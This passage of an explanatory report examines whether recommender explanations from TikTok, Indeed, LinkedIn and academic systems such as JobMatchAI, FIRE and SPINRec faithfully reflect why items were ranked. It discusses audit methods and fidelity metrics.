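"You commented on similar videos" states that the user commented on videos like this one and, because it appears in a list of reasons, implies that those comments helped lead TikTok to show them the video. Both claims are false for an account with no comments, since comments that don't exist cannot influence a ranking. Mousavi and colleagues could establish this without access to the ranker. The words "may include" don't excuse a false reason, and neither does Meta's hedge that there might be other reasons.

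A reason that fits the account's history is much harder to judge. Suppose a user has commented on one cooking video and watched a dozen others to the end. TikTok might recommend a recipe only because she watched those dozen videos, but cite her comment as the reason. Comparing the notice with her history would not reveal this.

The number of contradictions is therefore a minimum for the number of false reasons, and it depends on how the researchers set up the account. An account that never comments exposes every false mention of comments, while one that has liked, shared, commented and followed widely would expose almost none, even if TikTok attached its reasons at random. So 34% is not an error rate for ordinary users, because someone who comments every day might see the sentence just as often without it contradicting their activity.

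Checking the other reasons requires a definition of "similar". Mosnar and colleagues report that the 2024 audit treated two videos as similar if they had at least one hashtag in common. In their own data, the feeds of American accounts that behaved identically were 25–38% similar on a strict measure, the share of all the hashtags on two videos that appear on both. The feeds were 80–90% similar on a looser measure, which counted any match, even "cat" within "cutecat". An auditor who uses a loose measure will accept more of TikTok's reasons as accurate. The finding about comments doesn't depend on this choice, because an account that has posted no comments has not commented on similar videos under any definition.

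Comments are also a cleaner test than shares. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that tapping Share on every video to get its web address, a technique it attributes to the 2024 audit, might itself register as interest. The notice is behind the same button. If TikTok counts those taps as shares, "You shared similar videos" could result from that miscount. Opening the share panel doesn't post a comment, so notices about comments don't have this ambiguity.

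### Innocent causes

None of this shows that TikTok meant to mislead anyone. An explanation module could produce the false reason in several ways, and each would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | How the false reason would arise | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | People with similar tastes commented on such videos, and the module printed "you" | The reason becomes more common as the account builds up a history, especially on topics that attract many comments |
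| Loose template | The module uses "commented" for several kinds of interaction, such as opening the comments to read them | Accounts that read comments without posting get the reason more often than otherwise identical accounts that don't |
| Wrong records | TikTok credits the account with someone else's comments, perhaps from earlier use of the same device | The data TikTok holds on the account lists comments that it never made |
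| Filler | The module adds stock reasons to lengthen the list | The reason appears at about the same rate whatever the account does |

The first cause is plausible because TikTok tells users that it may recommend videos that people with similar interests liked, but none of the reasons in the launch announcement covers this. If the ranker relied on similar users' reactions, the module may have had no accurate explanation to choose.

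Researchers can check the third by requesting an account's data from TikTok under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Mosnar and colleagues did this for their own sock puppets and found the opposite error. The record of watched videos was almost exactly right, but for most accounts the data omitted the likes and follows they had made.

The sentence is false under all four causes, but the remedies differ. If the reason came from similar users, TikTok could correct the wording to give a reason with some connection to the ranking. Rewording would not help if the reason was filler, because filler has nothing to do with why the video appeared.

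### Cloned accounts

To find out which actions do affect the feed, researchers need accounts that differ in only one action. Kaplan and colleagues made them by cloning accounts. They ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched or skipped videos. They then altered the data to appear to come from a new account and sent it again. TikTok treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos.

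To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each, without sending TikTok any new signals. The clones received far more cooking videos than accounts with no history, and showed no statistically significant differences from one another or from the original. Their feeds were not identical, because TikTok's recommendations are partly random.

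The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, and had three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through the feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything. For the second phase, the researchers made four clones of the first account. Two skipped all videos, and two watched the videos on the topic but marked each one "Not Interested", an option in TikTok's share menu. In the final phase, one account of each pair continued as before and the other went back to watching videos on the topic. The researchers ran the whole sequence five times per topic.

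| Result | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos on the topic out of 200, account that watched them | 89 | 76 | 89 |
| Videos on the topic out of 200, baseline account | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs in which "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

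(A topic "returned" if the account that resumed watching received significantly more of it than its partner. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, decided which videos were on topic. It agreed with the majority of four human raters about 94–96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking counts are probably too low.)

A smaller test on cooking videos best isolates the effect of single actions. Among clones of the same account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for those that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped everything, and 4.75% for those that watched the cooking videos and then marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the baseline. The first and last groups both watched the videos, so the difference between them is due to the "Not Interested" button.

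Kaplan and colleagues did not collect "Why this video" notices, but their figures can be used to estimate how often a reason could be right. The baseline account received 17 cooking videos without watching any, so perhaps 17 of the other account's 89, about a fifth, would have arrived anyway. If TikTok had explained all 89 with "You watched similar videos", nobody could tell for which videos the reason was unnecessary. For sports betting, the same explanation would nearly always have been justified, since the baseline account received only three such videos. These estimates are rough because the baseline account's skipping may have discouraged cooking videos, and the other account had searched for its topic as well as watched videos about it.

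The same method could test the reason "You commented on similar videos." Researchers would make two sets of cloned accounts, have one set comment on cooking videos and keep everything else the same. If the comments made that reason more common but did not change the amount of cooking in the feed, the notices would be citing an action that had little effect on the ranking. If the feed changed and the notices did not, the notices would be omitting a factor that affected the ranking. The test would need many accounts and would still measure the effect of comments on the feed as a whole, not on any one video.

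Real users also behave less consistently than these accounts, which had a single topic of interest and never liked, shared, commented or followed. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't dismiss users' complaints that "Not Interested" doesn't work.

### How quickly the findings date

TikTok can change its ranker at any time. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, warned that their findings might not stay accurate for long. They found that following an account influenced the feed more than any other factor they tested. Mosnar and colleagues ran similar experiments in early 2025, more than three and a half years after the originals, and found that watching had the strongest effect. The average similarity between the feeds of accounts that behaved identically had dropped from 35% to 10%. In the original experiments, watching more than 75%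 of a video made little further difference, but in 2025 playing it four times had a strong effect.

It is unclear how much of this is due to changes at TikTok. The earlier studies had flaws. For example, some accounts watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than of the other videos. The 2025 study may also be skewed because it used TikTok's website. If the likes and follows missing from TikTok's records never reached the ranker, watching would look more important than it is. Mosnar and colleagues found the same gap in the records of ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected.

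Repeating the audits took about nine person-months over five months. The published code was incomplete or no longer available, and TikTok changed its pages several times during the study. The company also banned five of the accounts before the study ended and 15 more afterwards.

Mosnar and colleagues did not test the notices again, so the 34% describes the feature as it was before the audit came out in May 2024. TikTok may have corrected the sentence since then. Checking would take much less work than repeating a study of the ranker, because a researcher would only need to scroll with an account that never comments and record its notices.

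### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe, in plain language in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. The description must cover at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

Article 27 requires TikTok to describe its system in general. It does not require a reason for each video, although Article 26 requires information about each advert. TikTok could therefore comply without offering "Why this video", and a false notice would not by itself breach Article 27 if the general description were accurate.

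Researchers could test that description with cloned accounts. For example, Social Media Today reports that TikTok gives a user's country setting less weight than her interactions. Comparing clones that differ only in country setting with clones that differ only in interactions would show whether this is true. The largest platforms must also commission independent audits of their compliance with the law. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the resulting reports, including how they treat recommender transparency, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They recommend audits that simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds.

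## Indeed's job-match messages written by a language model

The job site Indeed has a language model write a new explanation for each recipient, while TikTok picks from a short list of stock sentences. In a feature called Invite to Apply, Indeed's own matching system picks a job for someone, and a GPT model from OpenAI writes a message saying why their background suits it. The message can mention a former employer or a particular skill, so it reads much more like an account of a real decision than TikTok's "You shared similar videos" does. How closely it follows the decision depends largely on what the GPT model receives from the matching system, which neither Indeed nor OpenAI has published.

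### How Indeed built the messages

According to OpenAI, Invite to Apply recommends jobs based on a person's résumé, Indeed profile and other qualifications. Indeed's earlier models gave brief explanations for the recommendations, and the company wanted more informative ones. In 2023 its engineers began with few-shot prompting, which means including a few examples of good answers in each request to the model. The explanations improved, but long prompts are expensive at Indeed's volume because every token, the small unit of text a language model processes, takes computing time. Indeed and OpenAI therefore fine-tuned a smaller GPT model, training it further for this one task, and got similar results with 60% fewer tokens.

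The team also used GPT-4 to generate more training data, wrote content guidelines and set up a team of annotators to label the generated text. The engineers used the labels as reference answers for automated evaluation. Indeed moved the fine-tuned model to dedicated computing capacity in January 2024, and the number of messages rose from 1 million to nearly 20 million a day.

Annotators could catch many errors, but whether they could catch an unfaithful explanation depends on what they saw. An annotator with the message, the résumé and the job advert can confirm that a candidate worked in a hospital and that the job involves patient care. To confirm that the hospital experience led to the match, she would also need data from the matching system. OpenAI doesn't specify what the annotators had or which qualities they labelled.

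### What the A/B test measured

Indeed ran an A/B test, showing the new messages to some users and the earlier version to others. The GPT messages led to 20% more started applications and 13% more of what OpenAI calls "downstream success".

OpenAI's article includes a sample of each version, addressed to a job seeker named Brenda. The old one suggests a caregiver job based on her experience at Northern Canal Medical Center. The new one suggests a similar job and emphasizes her patient care experience and the job's perks. Both versions gave a reason, so the test compared a brief explanation with a fuller one. If the versions differed only in their text, the text caused the increase.

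This measures uptake, or how many people act on a message. It doesn't show whether the message is faithful, because a fuller message could attract more applications by describing the match accurately, advertising the perks or just sounding more personal. The perks may be a good reason for Brenda to want the job even if they played no part in Indeed's choice of it.

The two measures can even favour different messages. Suppose, as an invented example, that the matching system picked the caregiver job mainly because Brenda had recently clicked on three similar adverts, but the message gives her time at the medical centre as the reason. A counterfactual test would delete the medical centre from her profile and run the matching system again. If the job still ranked first, the message would fail the test, though Brenda might find it persuasive and apply. The more faithful message, "You clicked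 on similar jobs", might well produce fewer applications, and a company that always keeps the version with more applications would then drop it.

The 13% is also hard to interpret. Indeed's article on the test describes it once as an increase in interviews and hires, and elsewhere as greater success later in the hiring process. Neither company says whether it refers to the total number of successes or the success rate per application. If successes per invitation rose by 13% while started applications rose by 20%, each application became about 6% less likely to succeed (1.13 ÷ 1.20 = 0.94). If the success rate per application rose by 13%, successes per invitation rose by about 36%. Only the second reading clearly supports OpenAI's conclusion that employers found the additional applicants a good fit.

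Both articles are also promotional, and they omit the sample sizes, the starting rates and the margins of error. A 20% difference is unlikely to be due to chance in a test that grew to millions of messages a day, but readers can't check how Indeed assigned people to the two groups.

One could defend the messages without claiming that they are faithful. If Brenda has the experience the employer wants, telling her so helps her decide whether to apply, whatever the matching system did. This argument is strong if she reads the message as information about the job, but weaker if she takes it as Indeed's reason for choosing her. She might then rewrite her résumé to get better invitations, even though the system chose her because of her clicks.

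### What Indeed has disclosed about the inputs

Indeed's public material doesn't list what the GPT model receives for Invite to Apply. If it receives only the profile and the job advert, its explanation of why the matching system paired them would be a guess. The guess would usually sound sensible, since a competent matching system tends to pair people with jobs that resemble their experience. The model might also receive the factors that contributed most to the match, in which case the message could be faithful. Indeed hasn't published a fidelity test either, so the evidence doesn't show whether the messages accurately explain the matches.

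The closest clue concerns another Indeed product, Smart Sourcing, which finds candidates for employers. According to Indeed's guide for employers, the matching uses job descriptions, résumés, profiles and job seekers' activity on the site, and learns from employers' actions, such as clicking "not a match". For the outreach messages that AI drafts to these candidates, the guide lists only job details and résumés. If that list is complete, the messages cannot mention activity on the site or employers' past choices, even when these determined the match. But Indeed may have simplified the list, and an outreach message is meant more to start a conversation than to explain a match.

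Indeed has since added explanations for employers too. Candidate Highlights summarizes a résumé to suggest why someone could fit a job or where there are gaps. Indeed's *Smart Screening* describes a tool that gives each application a "Smart Fit" score and highlights key skills. Invite to Apply was still using OpenAI's models in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *How Indeed uses AI to help evolve the job search* (2026). In that interview, Indeed's chief revenue officer, Maggie Hulce, said that AI makes recommendations more transparent and helps people understand why a job suits them, but she gave no measure of the reasons' accuracy. She also said that about 70% of applications to paid Sponsored Jobs come from AI recommendations. Neither article about the A/B test mentions whether payment affects who gets an invitation.

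### LinkedIn's fit ratings

LinkedIn has published more about its own system. *LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that rates a member's fit for a job as low, medium or high. If the member clicks "Show Reason", a second model compares her profile with the job's requirements line by line. LinkedIn separated the two models because members see the rating by default and seldom ask for the reasons, so the rating model gets about 30 times as many requests. The rating model responds within 0.3 seconds in 95% of cases, and the explanation model within 7.2 seconds.

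To train the two smaller models, LinkedIn first prompted a large model, such as GPT-4o, to extract a job's qualifications, compare them with a profile, reason about the fit and only then give a rating. Reviewers kept the good outputs, and LinkedIn used these to train its own model, which became the teacher for the two smaller ones. One learned to predict the teacher's rating directly from the profile and the job, without any written reasoning, and the other learned to write reasons. The large model wrote its reasoning before giving its rating, but in the final product the explanation model justifies a rating that another model produced.

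The explanation model receives the same profile and job requirements as the rating model, and "optionally" the rating itself. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the two models consistent is a challenge. If the rating model gave a nurse a "medium" and the explanation model found that she met every requirement, she could not tell which was wrong. LinkedIn evaluated the explanations with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text (here, the teacher's explanation), and had people check for invented facts. An explanation could do well on both tests and still contradict the rating, and the paper does not report how often explanations and ratings agree.

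Using the same inputs does rule out some errors. LinkedIn shortens job descriptions by about 80%, keeping the requirements and leaving out material such as company benefits. The explanation model is therefore unlikely to cite a benefit as a reason, which the GPT message to Brenda may have done.

The larger gap is between the rating and the order of the jobs. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes the training data for LinkedIn's job recommendations and search, in which an application counts as a positive example and a skipped or dismissed job as a negative one. A model trained this way predicts whether a member will apply, not whether she is qualified. Employers' bids can also affect the order, as Pourbabaee and colleagues showed. A faithful explanation of a "high" rating would therefore describe the member's fit for the job without explaining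 why that job appeared above the others.

(Some hiring companies have a language model do the scoring as well. HireVue's *Science-Based Matching* (2026), for instance, describes a system in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rates candidates against a rubric.)

### LinkedIn's templates for sales staff

LinkedIn's sales representatives get explanations that start from the predictive model itself. Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad (2021), in *CrystalCandle*, describe a tool that explains predictions about LinkedIn's corporate customers, such as how likely a company is to buy more job slots, to help representatives decide which customers to contact. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, makes the job-slot prediction from over 100 features. CrystalCandle then uses feature attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction for that customer, and inserts the values of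 the top features into sentences people wrote in advance.

In one example, the features about views per job have a top importance of 0.6, those about purchased job slots 0.4, and those about viewers per job 0.3. CrystalCandle ranks the sentences for these groups by top importance and drops the one about viewers because it largely repeats the one about views. The representative first reads that views per job changed, then that the customer purchased 30 job slots.

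People can alter this selection by lowering the weight of a feature that predicts well but isn't very informative to sales representatives. If they gave all the viewing features a weight of 0.5, the sentence about views would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the one about job slots would come first, even though the predictive model had not changed. They can also set a threshold so that the sentence about views appears only if views rose by more than 10%, in which case the explanation would leave out a steep fall in views even if it had strongly influenced the prediction.

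The sentences can also include facts that the predictive model never received. In an example from the paper, a customer spent 15 hours browsing websites, with one site visited most. The model receives the number of hours but not the name of the site. The templates can mislead more subtly, because they determine what a sentence reports about a feature. "Views per job changed from 200 to 300" presents the increase as the reason, when the model may have responded mostly to last month's total of 300.

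These choices are reasonable for a sales tool, and LinkedIn's account of them is more open than anything Facebook published about how it picked one reason for an advert. But they mean that the attribution scores support only part of what a representative reads. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a later version that can also move up the reasons representatives can most easily act on.

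LinkedIn judged CrystalCandle mainly by uptake. Yang and colleagues cite the view that user satisfaction is the only reasonable measure of an explanation's success, which conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human opinion can't establish faithfulness. Ten sales representatives rated the recommendations 3.5 out of 5 on average for helpfulness. In an A/B test, 17.0% of opportunities to sell more job slots succeeded with the alerts and 14.0% without them (p = 0.084). Jena and colleagues found 8.08% higher growth in renewals for accounts where representatives saw scores and explanations. The comparison accounts had neither, so the explanations may have contributed nothing beyond the scores. Indeed's test was better in this respect because both groups received a recommendation with a reason.

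### JobMatchAI's six scores

A language model can produce more natural text than a template, and engineers can limit the information it receives. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, gave ChatGPT a graph of the connections their recommender had weighted most heavily and asked it to summarize them. The candidates preferred brief written explanations like these to charts, but the study interviewed only two candidates, and the researchers had picked the examples partly because they seemed sensible.

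Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) apply the same idea more strictly in *JobMatchAI*. Their job-search system computes six scores between 0 and 1 for each job and combines them in a weighted sum. The language model receives the six scores and supporting evidence, such as a link between a candidate's skill and a related one in the advert, but not the résumé or the advert itself. Vyas and colleagues claim the model can therefore explain a ranking but "cannot hallucinate a high one".

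The table applies the system's default weights to two jobs with invented scores.

| Factor | Weight | Job A's score | Job B's score | A's weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill match | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.14 |
| Experience | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Location | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +0.15 |
| Salary | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Company fit | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.02 |
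| Weighted total | | 0.735 | 0.705 | +0.03 |

The claim holds for the numbers. The system computes the totals before the language model writes anything, so the wording can't change A's 0.735 or the order. But the text can be wrong about what produced the total. A's highest scores are for location and company fit, and a language model that saw only the scores might write that the company was a main reason for the match. Company fit supplies 0.05 of the total, the smallest contribution of the six. Vyas and colleagues don't list the weights among the model's inputs, although they say that the explanations reflect any changes a user makes to the weights.

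Even a correct account of A's total may not explain its rank. Experience contributes the most to A's total, at 0.20, but it contributes the same amount to B's, so removing it from both leaves A ahead by the same 0.03. Removing location instead puts B ahead, 0.705 to 0.585. The language model would need B's scores too to identify this difference.

Semantic similarity is harder to explain than the other factors. The system computes it by comparing two lists of 384 numbers, one for the candidate and one for the job. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, so the language model's message can include a similarity of 0.7 but not which experience or requirement produced it. The factor has a weight of only 0.10, yet if A's similarity were 0.3 instead of 0.7, A's score would drop to 0.695 and B would rank first.

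The six scores also don't cover the earlier stages, in which the system collects jobs through three kinds of search, merges the lists and removes jobs that fail fixed requirements such as visa sponsorship. In tests, the top 100 jobs in the merged list included 35% of the relevant jobs, compared with 57% for keyword search alone.

Vyas and colleagues audited 95 explanations written for 16 user profiles, comparing the explanations with the scores behind them. Indeed and LinkedIn have not reported making this comparison.

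| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| Mentions the factor that contributed most | 67 of 95 (70.5%) |
| Presents a factor scoring below 0.5 as a weakness | 86 of 91 (94.5%) |
| Makes no unsupported claims | 95 of 95 (100%) |

Finding no unsupported claims in 95 explanations is encouraging, but even if the explanations were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The omissions matter more. For strong matches, 93.8% of explanations mentioned the top factor, but for medium and weak ones only 58–59% did, because those explanations focused on what didn't fit. So a user who wonders why a poor match is on her list is the least likely to find out. The researchers searched for keywords and may have missed indirect references, so the real figures could be higher. On the other hand, an explanation passed even if it mentioned the top factor only as a minor point.

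In a separate study, 20 people rated the explanations 4.17 out of 5 for helpfulness and the jobs 3.92 for relevance. Like Indeed's data on applications, these ratings measure how people respond to the text, and the participants could not have known when an explanation left out the top factor.

An explanation can also match the scores and still be wrong about the candidate. On 45 labelled résumés, JobMatchAI's skill extractor was right about 94% of the skills it listed but found only 12% of those it should have. If it misses a developer's experience with React, a programming tool, the ranker will score her as though she had none, and a faithful explanation will list that supposed lack of experience as a weakness. JobMatchAI lets users check the extracted profile, so she could notice the omission.

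## Recommender research: explanations learned from customer reviews

JobMatchAI's language model receives the ranker's scores before it writes anything. In much academic work on recommenders, researchers use a simpler method. They train a text generator to reproduce a customer's review of an item, and call the output an explanation of why the system recommended it. Reviews are plentiful and give many reasons for liking an item, such as a quiet room or a long-lasting battery. But these are the customer's reasons, and the ranker may have recommended the item because of other factors.

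### What a generator learns from a review

Suppose a hotel guest writes that the pool was lovely and the staff were kind. During training, a typical generator receives one list of numbers representing the guest and another representing the hotel, and learns to make the words of her review more probable. After training on many thousands of reviews, it can write a believable sentence about a guest and a hotel that never appeared together in its training data.

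This process doesn't use the ranker's reasons. The guest wrote her review after her stay, but a ranker has to choose the hotel beforehand. It may have had no data on how kind the staff were, and it may have put the hotel first because people with similar bookings chose it, a reason she could not have known. A generator could therefore predict her review word for word and still leave out everything the ranker used.

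Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, argue that this practice confuses a user's opinion with the system's reasoning. Many of these generators also predict the customer's rating from the same two lists of numbers, but this connects the text only loosely to the prediction, because the training doesn't require the sentence to mention whatever determined the rating. Sani and colleagues found that even the tone of the text often failed to match the predicted rating.

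The standard measures don't reveal the problem either. BLEU, like the ROUGE measure that LinkedIn used, scores an explanation by how much wording it shares with a reference text, here the customer's review. In an example from *FIRE*, the review praises the skyline view from a rooftop bar at sunset, and the generated sentence describes watching the sun go down from the top-floor lounge. The two mean nearly the same, but the BLEU score is 0.00. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, errs in the other direction, giving 0.94 to the scrambled sentence "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I." Even a similarity measure without these flaws would compare the explanation with the customer's review rather than with the ranker.

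These generators also have trouble predicting what the customer wrote. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, used a language model to split Amazon reviews into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap". They checked six generators against these statements in five product categories. On average, the reviews supported only 4% to 33% of what the generators wrote, depending on the generator and the category, even though the BERTScores looked excellent, ranging from 0.81 to 0.90.

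The unsupported statements were not necessarily false. If a customer's review of a sweater covers only the fit, a correct sentence about its colour counts as unsupported. The language models that extracted and judged the statements will also have made mistakes. Still, the gap is too wide to treat high similarity as a sign of accuracy. Even perfect scores on Kabongo and Guigue's measures would show only that a generator can predict reviews.

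A prediction of what a shopper would say in her own review could help her choose, much as Indeed's messages might help a job seeker. But the shop shouldn't present that prediction as the reason for the recommendation.

### FIRE: from attributions to sentences

FIRE also starts from reviews, but uses them as data for the recommender instead of as examples of what an explanation should say. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, extracts from the training reviews what each customer needed and what each item offered. FIRE groups similar phrases into clusters, such as "reliable service". For every user and item, it records how many reviews mention each cluster and the sum of those reviews' ratings.

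XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, takes these numbers and predicts whether the user's opinion of the item will be positive, neutral or negative. FIRE then applies SHAP, a feature attribution method that uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among its inputs. GPT-4.1 mini receives the predicted opinion and the names of the clusters with the largest shares, up to five, and writes 20 to 30 words that link a user's need to a feature of the item. Sani and colleagues give the example of a hotel that suits the user because "it has a well-equipped gym, and exercise is important to you".

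This improves on imitating reviews because the text generator starts from inputs that the model actually used, but some information is still lost. A cluster such as "cleanliness" stands for two numbers, how often reviews mention it and how high their ratings were, and the explanation doesn't distinguish them. FIRE also selects clusters by the absolute size of their share, so the list can include one that counted against the item. As Sani and colleagues describe it, the prompt contains the cluster names and the overall prediction, but not whether each cluster raised or lowered that prediction. If poor breakfasts lowered a hotel's score but the prediction was positive anyway, the language model could present breakfast as an attraction.

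FIRE's format causes another difficulty because it asks for a user's need, an item's feature and a logical link between them. Sometimes all the influential clusters describe the user, so the explanation names no feature of the item. Sani and colleagues count this as a failure, but such an explanation may be the most faithful one available, because XGBoost relied on the user's general habits. The language model also adds the logical link itself. It may connect exercise to the gym, for example, when XGBoost treated them as separate numbers that each raised the prediction.

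The researchers tested FIRE on hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, film and television reviews from Amazon, and restaurant reviews from Yelp, about two million reviews in total. The table compares FIRE with PETER, a generator trained to write reviews, and PRAG, which builds its text from sentences retrieved from past reviews.

| Measure (Tripadvisor / Amazon / Yelp) | PETER | PRAG | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
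| Accuracy of predicted opinion (F1, maximum 1) | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.72 / 0.65 |
| Explanation names the same user need as the review | 31% / 24% / 35% | 46% / 48% / 50% | 56% / 57% / 50% |
| Explanation names the same item feature as the review | 14% / 13% / 17% | 22% / 36% / 29% | 24% / 50% / 26% |
| Share of generated sentences that are distinct | 8% / 31% / 10% | 97% / 91% / 77% | 99% / 91% / 95% |

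FIRE's explanations are far more varied than PETER's, which repeat lines like "the pool is nice", and FIRE's predictions are no less accurate. On Yelp, PRAG ties with FIRE on one of the measures in the two middle rows and does better on the other, although Sani and colleagues say that FIRE consistently beats every other generator on those rows.

Those two rows are also the paper's main evidence that the explanations match the model's logic, but they compare the explanations with customers' reviews, the standard the paper set out to replace. If the model predicted that a guest would like a hotel because of its location, and she later praised its breakfast, a faithful explanation would cite the location and fail the test. Variety is not evidence of faithfulness either, because faithful explanations of a ranker that relies on the same few factors for most users should be repetitive.

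An easy direct test would be to set FIRE's numbers for "gym" and "exercise" to zero, run XGBoost again and see whether the prediction changes. Sani and colleagues report no such test, and its result would apply only to FIRE's own model, which predicts one of three opinions and does not order items. Two hotels with positive predictions could receive equally good explanations, and a reader would still not learn why one ranked first.

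### Deleting items from a user's history

Researchers who explain recommendations by pointing to a user's past choices do run this kind of test. They delete the items named in the explanation and record how far the recommended item falls in the ranking.

A hypothetical film service recommends *Dune* to a user who has watched four films. Its ranker adds up a score for each candidate film from the user's history.

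| Film in the history | *Dune* | *Babe* | *Chocolat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *Blade Runner* | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *Amélie* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *Paddington* | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the explanation is "because you watched *Amélie*", deleting *Amélie* lowers *Dune*'s score to 0.8, and *Dune* stays first. If the explanation is "because you watched *Alien*", deleting *Alien* lowers *Dune*'s score to 0.5, behind *Babe* at 0.7 and *Chocolat* at 0.6. The second explanation therefore has higher fidelity.

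Barkan and colleagues turn such results into several scores. The simplest is whether the item is still in the top five or ten. A second is the item's new score divided by its old one, which gives 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 for *Alien* and 0.89 for *Amélie*. A third is 1 ÷ log₂(1 + rank), which drops from 1 to 0.5 when *Dune* falls from first place to third. The researchers also reverse the test by keeping only the named items. With *Alien* alone, *Dune* scores 0.4, or 44% of its original score.

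Their own method, SPINRec, looks for the past items that matter most by comparing the user's history with another person's. It moves from the other history to the user's in small steps and tracks how the recommended item's score responds. The contribution of each past item is

contribution = (value in the user's history − value in the other history) × average effect on the score along the way,

where the value is 1 if the person chose the item and 0 if not. The contributions add up to the difference between the two people's scores for the recommended item. An empty history would be the obvious starting point, but Barkan and colleagues argue that it tells the method nothing about items the user has not chosen, although rankers learn from those too. SPINRec therefore samples about ten real histories and keeps the explanation that does best on a fidelity score.

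They tested it with three recommenders. Matrix factorization represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and compares the two. A variational autoencoder compresses a user's history and then reconstructs it, filling in items she may like. Neural collaborative filtering combines matrix factorization with a neural network. The table shows how often the top recommendation stayed in the top five after the researchers deleted four items, so lower figures are better. (They also used data from Pinterest, and published those results with their code.)

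| Recommender | Data | SPINRec | Same method from an empty history | Most similar past items | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Films | 91% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| Variational autoencoder | Films | 69% | 77% | 91% | 98% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Films | 64% | 71% | 76% | 93% |
| Matrix factorization | Music | 46% | 49% | 59% | 75% |
| Variational autoencoder | Music | 50% | 57% | 67% | 80% |
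| Neural collaborative filtering | Music | 46% | 49% | 64% | 76% |

SPINRec has the best result in every row. It beats the simpler version that starts from an empty history by 0.5 to 8.3 percentage points. The poor figures for SHAP come from a crude version that sorted past items into ten groups instead of scoring each one. DeepSHAP, a faster approximation, came much closer to SPINRec, at 49% in the last row.

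The column of most similar past items is the most relevant to real websites, because a shop can easily produce "because you watched" messages by finding the past items that most resemble the new one, without using the ranker. In all six rows, these items had less effect on the ranker's output than the ones SPINRec found, though the difference was small for matrix factorization on films.

Film recommendations look more resistant to deletions than music recommendations partly because film users have longer histories. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke, 2026) uses a film dataset with about 95 ratings per user and a music dataset with about 27. In similar data, deleting four items would remove roughly 4% of an average film history but 15% of a music history. With matrix factorization on films, the top recommendation kept 94% of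 its score after SPINRec's four deletions. Results for deleting four random items would be a useful comparison, but the published tables don't include them.

### What the deletion test misses

Deletion can fail to detect a real reason when another item can replace it. Suppose the ranker in the example adds 0.8 to *Dune*'s score if the user has watched at least one science-fiction film, and nothing more for a second. The total is still 0.9. Deleting either *Alien* or *Blade Runner* alone changes nothing, because the other film is enough for the 0.8. Deleting both drops *Dune* to 0.1 and last place. "Because you watched *Alien*" would fail the test, although watching *Alien* was enough for *Dune* to be recommended.

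Deleting more items soon makes the explanation too long to use. Varasteh and colleagues deleted items from a user's history one at a time until the recommended item had fallen ten places. They ordered the deletions using several methods, including LXR, which trains a model to predict the most influential past items. In most conditions, most users needed more than five deletions, which the researchers suspect is more than people could easily follow. For some users, no number of deletions was enough, often because the recommended item was so popular that the ranker would suggest it to almost anyone. The faithful explanation might then be that nearly everyone likes the item, but an explanation module limited to the user's history could not say so.

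They also criticize the common practice of deleting a percentage of each history. A tenth of a history could be three items for one user and thirty for another, and only the shorter list would fit in a message. Some published scores average over deletions of up to the whole history, so a method's choice of the fortieth item affects its score as well as its choice of the second.

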